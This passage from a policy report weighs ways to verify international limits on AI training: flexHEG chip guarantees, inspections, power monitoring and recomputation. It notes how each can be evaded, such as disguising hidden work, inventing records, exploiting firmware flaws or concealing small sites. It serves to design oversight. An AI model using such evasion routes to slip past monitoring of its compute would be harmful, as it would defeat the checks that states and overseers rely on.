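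| Power and network monitoring | Whether activity roughly matches the declared work | Needs development | Disguise hidden work as declared work |
| Sampled recomputation | Whether declared work happened as claimed | Has unsolved technical problems | Invent convincing records |
| FlexHEG receipts | Specific facts about a model or a chip's work | Two to four years at best | Exploit a firmware flaw or open the casing |

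### What flexHEGs would add

The simpler methods are available sooner and are harder to defeat all at once. One firmware flaw could compromise every flexHEG chip of the same design, while a bribed inspector compromises only the sites that inspector visits. Each side can also choose and control much of its own equipment, so rivals don't have to agree on a single device. None of these methods lets a foreign government stop a country's chips remotely.

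The security record of existing chips supports this caution. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A flaw in the silicon itself may be impossible to fix with an update, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate guarantee processor would avoid some of these problems because its designers could put security ahead of speed, but Baker and colleagues say dedicated security devices also have a poor record.

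Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods could make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough not to need extremely secure or private verification. They also recommend keeping inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence available in case flexHEGs aren't ready in time.

The case for flexHEGs is strongest when states have little trust in each other. Recomputation requires a developer to put its model and code on a rival's computers, even if the developer's own guards surround the building. Inspections require regular access to some of a country's most sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control suggests that many governments would refuse. A flexHEG would check the work where it happens and release only the agreed statement. It could also support more precise promises, such as running every copy of a model with its safeguards on, which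 inspectors could hardly check across millions of chips.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI could cause harm so severe that penalties afterward would be pointless, and that an agreement therefore has to prevent violations. Inspectors can have the power cut at a site they know about, but only rules or licenses on the chips themselves could restrain chips at a site nobody has found. These would not cover older chips without the device, so states would still have to find those by other means.

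Whether simpler verification would do depends mainly on how precise the promise is and how much each state is willing to show its rival. FlexHEGs add little when a state promises to switch off a data center, because a camera can check that, but they add much more when the promise concerns how a secret model is trained.

### Development times and AI forecasts

On Petrie and Aarne's schedules, work started in late 2026 could produce the versions of flexHEGs that are quicker to develop between late 2028 and late 2030. Fully integrated devices would replace older chips between mid-2030 and late 2034.

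Forecasts of AI progress differ by far more than this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

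At the slow end, the median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of the term, and the institute has said recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

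These forecasts describe different events, and a dangerous capability could come before any of them. On OpenAI's schedule, no version of the device would be ready in time. On Clark's, the quickest version might be ready just in time if everything went well. The Metaculus date leaves time for the quicker versions and perhaps for integrated ones. If the median expert is right, engineers would have time to start again after a failed first design.

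A delay would also give inspectors more chips to watch. If the world's AI computing power kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay would make the stock of chips without flexHEGs about six times larger, and inspectors would have to watch those chips until they were too old to matter.

States that needed an agreement before the hardware was ready would have to make promises that existing methods can check, such as limits on cluster size. The worst response would be to sign a precise limit and assume that the hardware will eventually be able to verify it, because for years neither side could tell whether the other was complying.

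Petrie and colleagues think development would be worthwhile even if the devices came late. A few prototypes could support private tests of models between rivals, and better verification would probably still matter after very powerful AI arrived. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a third-party project would cost at most $100 million, which is less than 0.1% of the $120 billion in the replacement example above.

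### Choosing a mix

A team designing an agreement could work through four questions.

1. Can people verify the promise by counting chips or seeing that machines are off? If so, inspections and cameras are enough at known sites. If the promise concerns what the chips computed, the team should ask whether a cruder promise would achieve nearly the same thing.
2. Would each state let a rival's computers rerun samples of its work inside a guarded building? If so, recomputation, backed by power and network monitoring, may be enough once its technical problems are solved. If not, the agreement needs a device like a flexHEG that checks the work on site.
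3. When does the promise have to take effect? If it is less than about two years away, the agreement has to begin with methods that already work, whatever the answer to the previous question.
4. Would a violation leave time to respond? If so, proof of compliance is probably enough. If one violation could do irreversible harm, or the likely violators don't fear punishment, the agreement needs control over the chips themselves. Until enforcement on the chip is ready, that means keeping them in monitored buildings where someone can cut the power.

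Every mix should include intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because inspections of declared sites won't reveal a hidden one.

### An urgent one-year halt

If two blocs wanted to stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for a year, starting within weeks, FlexHEGs could not be ready in time. The blocs would need to define the halt in terms of something inspectors can observe.

Countries could declare their data centers and move chips into fewer, monitored buildings, as Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. They would switch off the chips they could not verify, and cameras would show that nobody had switched them back on. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since one operator can cut the power to a whole building.

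Shutting down everything would also stop the AI services that people and companies use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an alternative in which monitored chips may run existing models but not train large new ones. Power readings can help distinguish the two kinds of work, and the blocs could also limit bandwidth between servers to make large training runs harder. If the halt covered AI research as well, classifiers would have to check users' prompts and models' answers for forbidden work. Governments and companies would probably object to this monitoring much more than to cameras.

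A state could still hide a small site. The 3,200 chips that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would draw only about 3 MW, well below what satellites reliably detect. But training a model with ten times that much computation in the same time would take about 32,000 chips and more than 30 MW. Satellites would probably notice a site that size unless the state took great care to conceal it.

Simple methods might therefore be good enough for one year if a model slightly over the limit would give its owner little advantage, but not if such a model would be dangerous in itself. FlexHEGs on new chips would not solve this either, because the hidden site could use old chips.

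The halt would also be easy to abandon. A government could expel the inspectors and turn its machines back on the same day. The blocs could slow a restart by removing the network cards from idle servers and storing them under joint guard. Their engineers could also spend the year designing a flexHEG together and testing tamper-evident enclosures on the idle machines. The enclosures might then be ready if the blocs renewed the halt.

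### A lasting regime

FlexHEGs are most useful when the blocs distrust each other, want to keep their models secret, have time to build better verification, and want an agreement that people can't check by looking at machines. An example is an agreement that lasts for decades, with a training limit that falls as algorithms improve, required tests for powerful models, and rules about where those models run.

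Simple methods also become less effective over time, because as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, smaller hidden sites become enough to train one. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that searching for hidden sites will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones does. A lasting regime should therefore start tracking new chips from the factory as soon as possible, even before they have flexHEGs, so that fewer go missing while satellites can still find most large sites.

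For new chips, the best starting point is probably a flexHEG set to prove compliance without blocking anything. Older chips would stay in monitored buildings until their owners retired them, and samples of their work would be recomputed. Power and network monitoring would continue at some sites with flexHEGs, so that each side could compare the receipts with evidence from separate equipment. Inspectors could then investigate sites where the receipts and power readings disagreed.

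Licenses could be added later to deal with chips that disappear. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small, known group of a state's own chips issue licenses to the rest of its chips, while a rival monitors every message to and from that group. The rival could see whether a missing chip had received a license but could not shut down any chips itself. The state could still license chips at a secret site, but it could not easily do so unnoticed. It would need to store backup issuing chips somewhere very secure, since sabotage of the group could otherwise stop all its computers.

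The blocs would also have to decide when flexHEGs could replace the more intrusive inspections. A sensible test would be to run both systems together for perhaps two years and require that every discrepancy between their results have an innocent explanation that both sides accept. The agreement should keep the inspections in force until the devices pass. If the inspections instead ended on a fixed date, a state that wanted less scrutiny could drag out the joint design work so that they ended before the replacement was ready.
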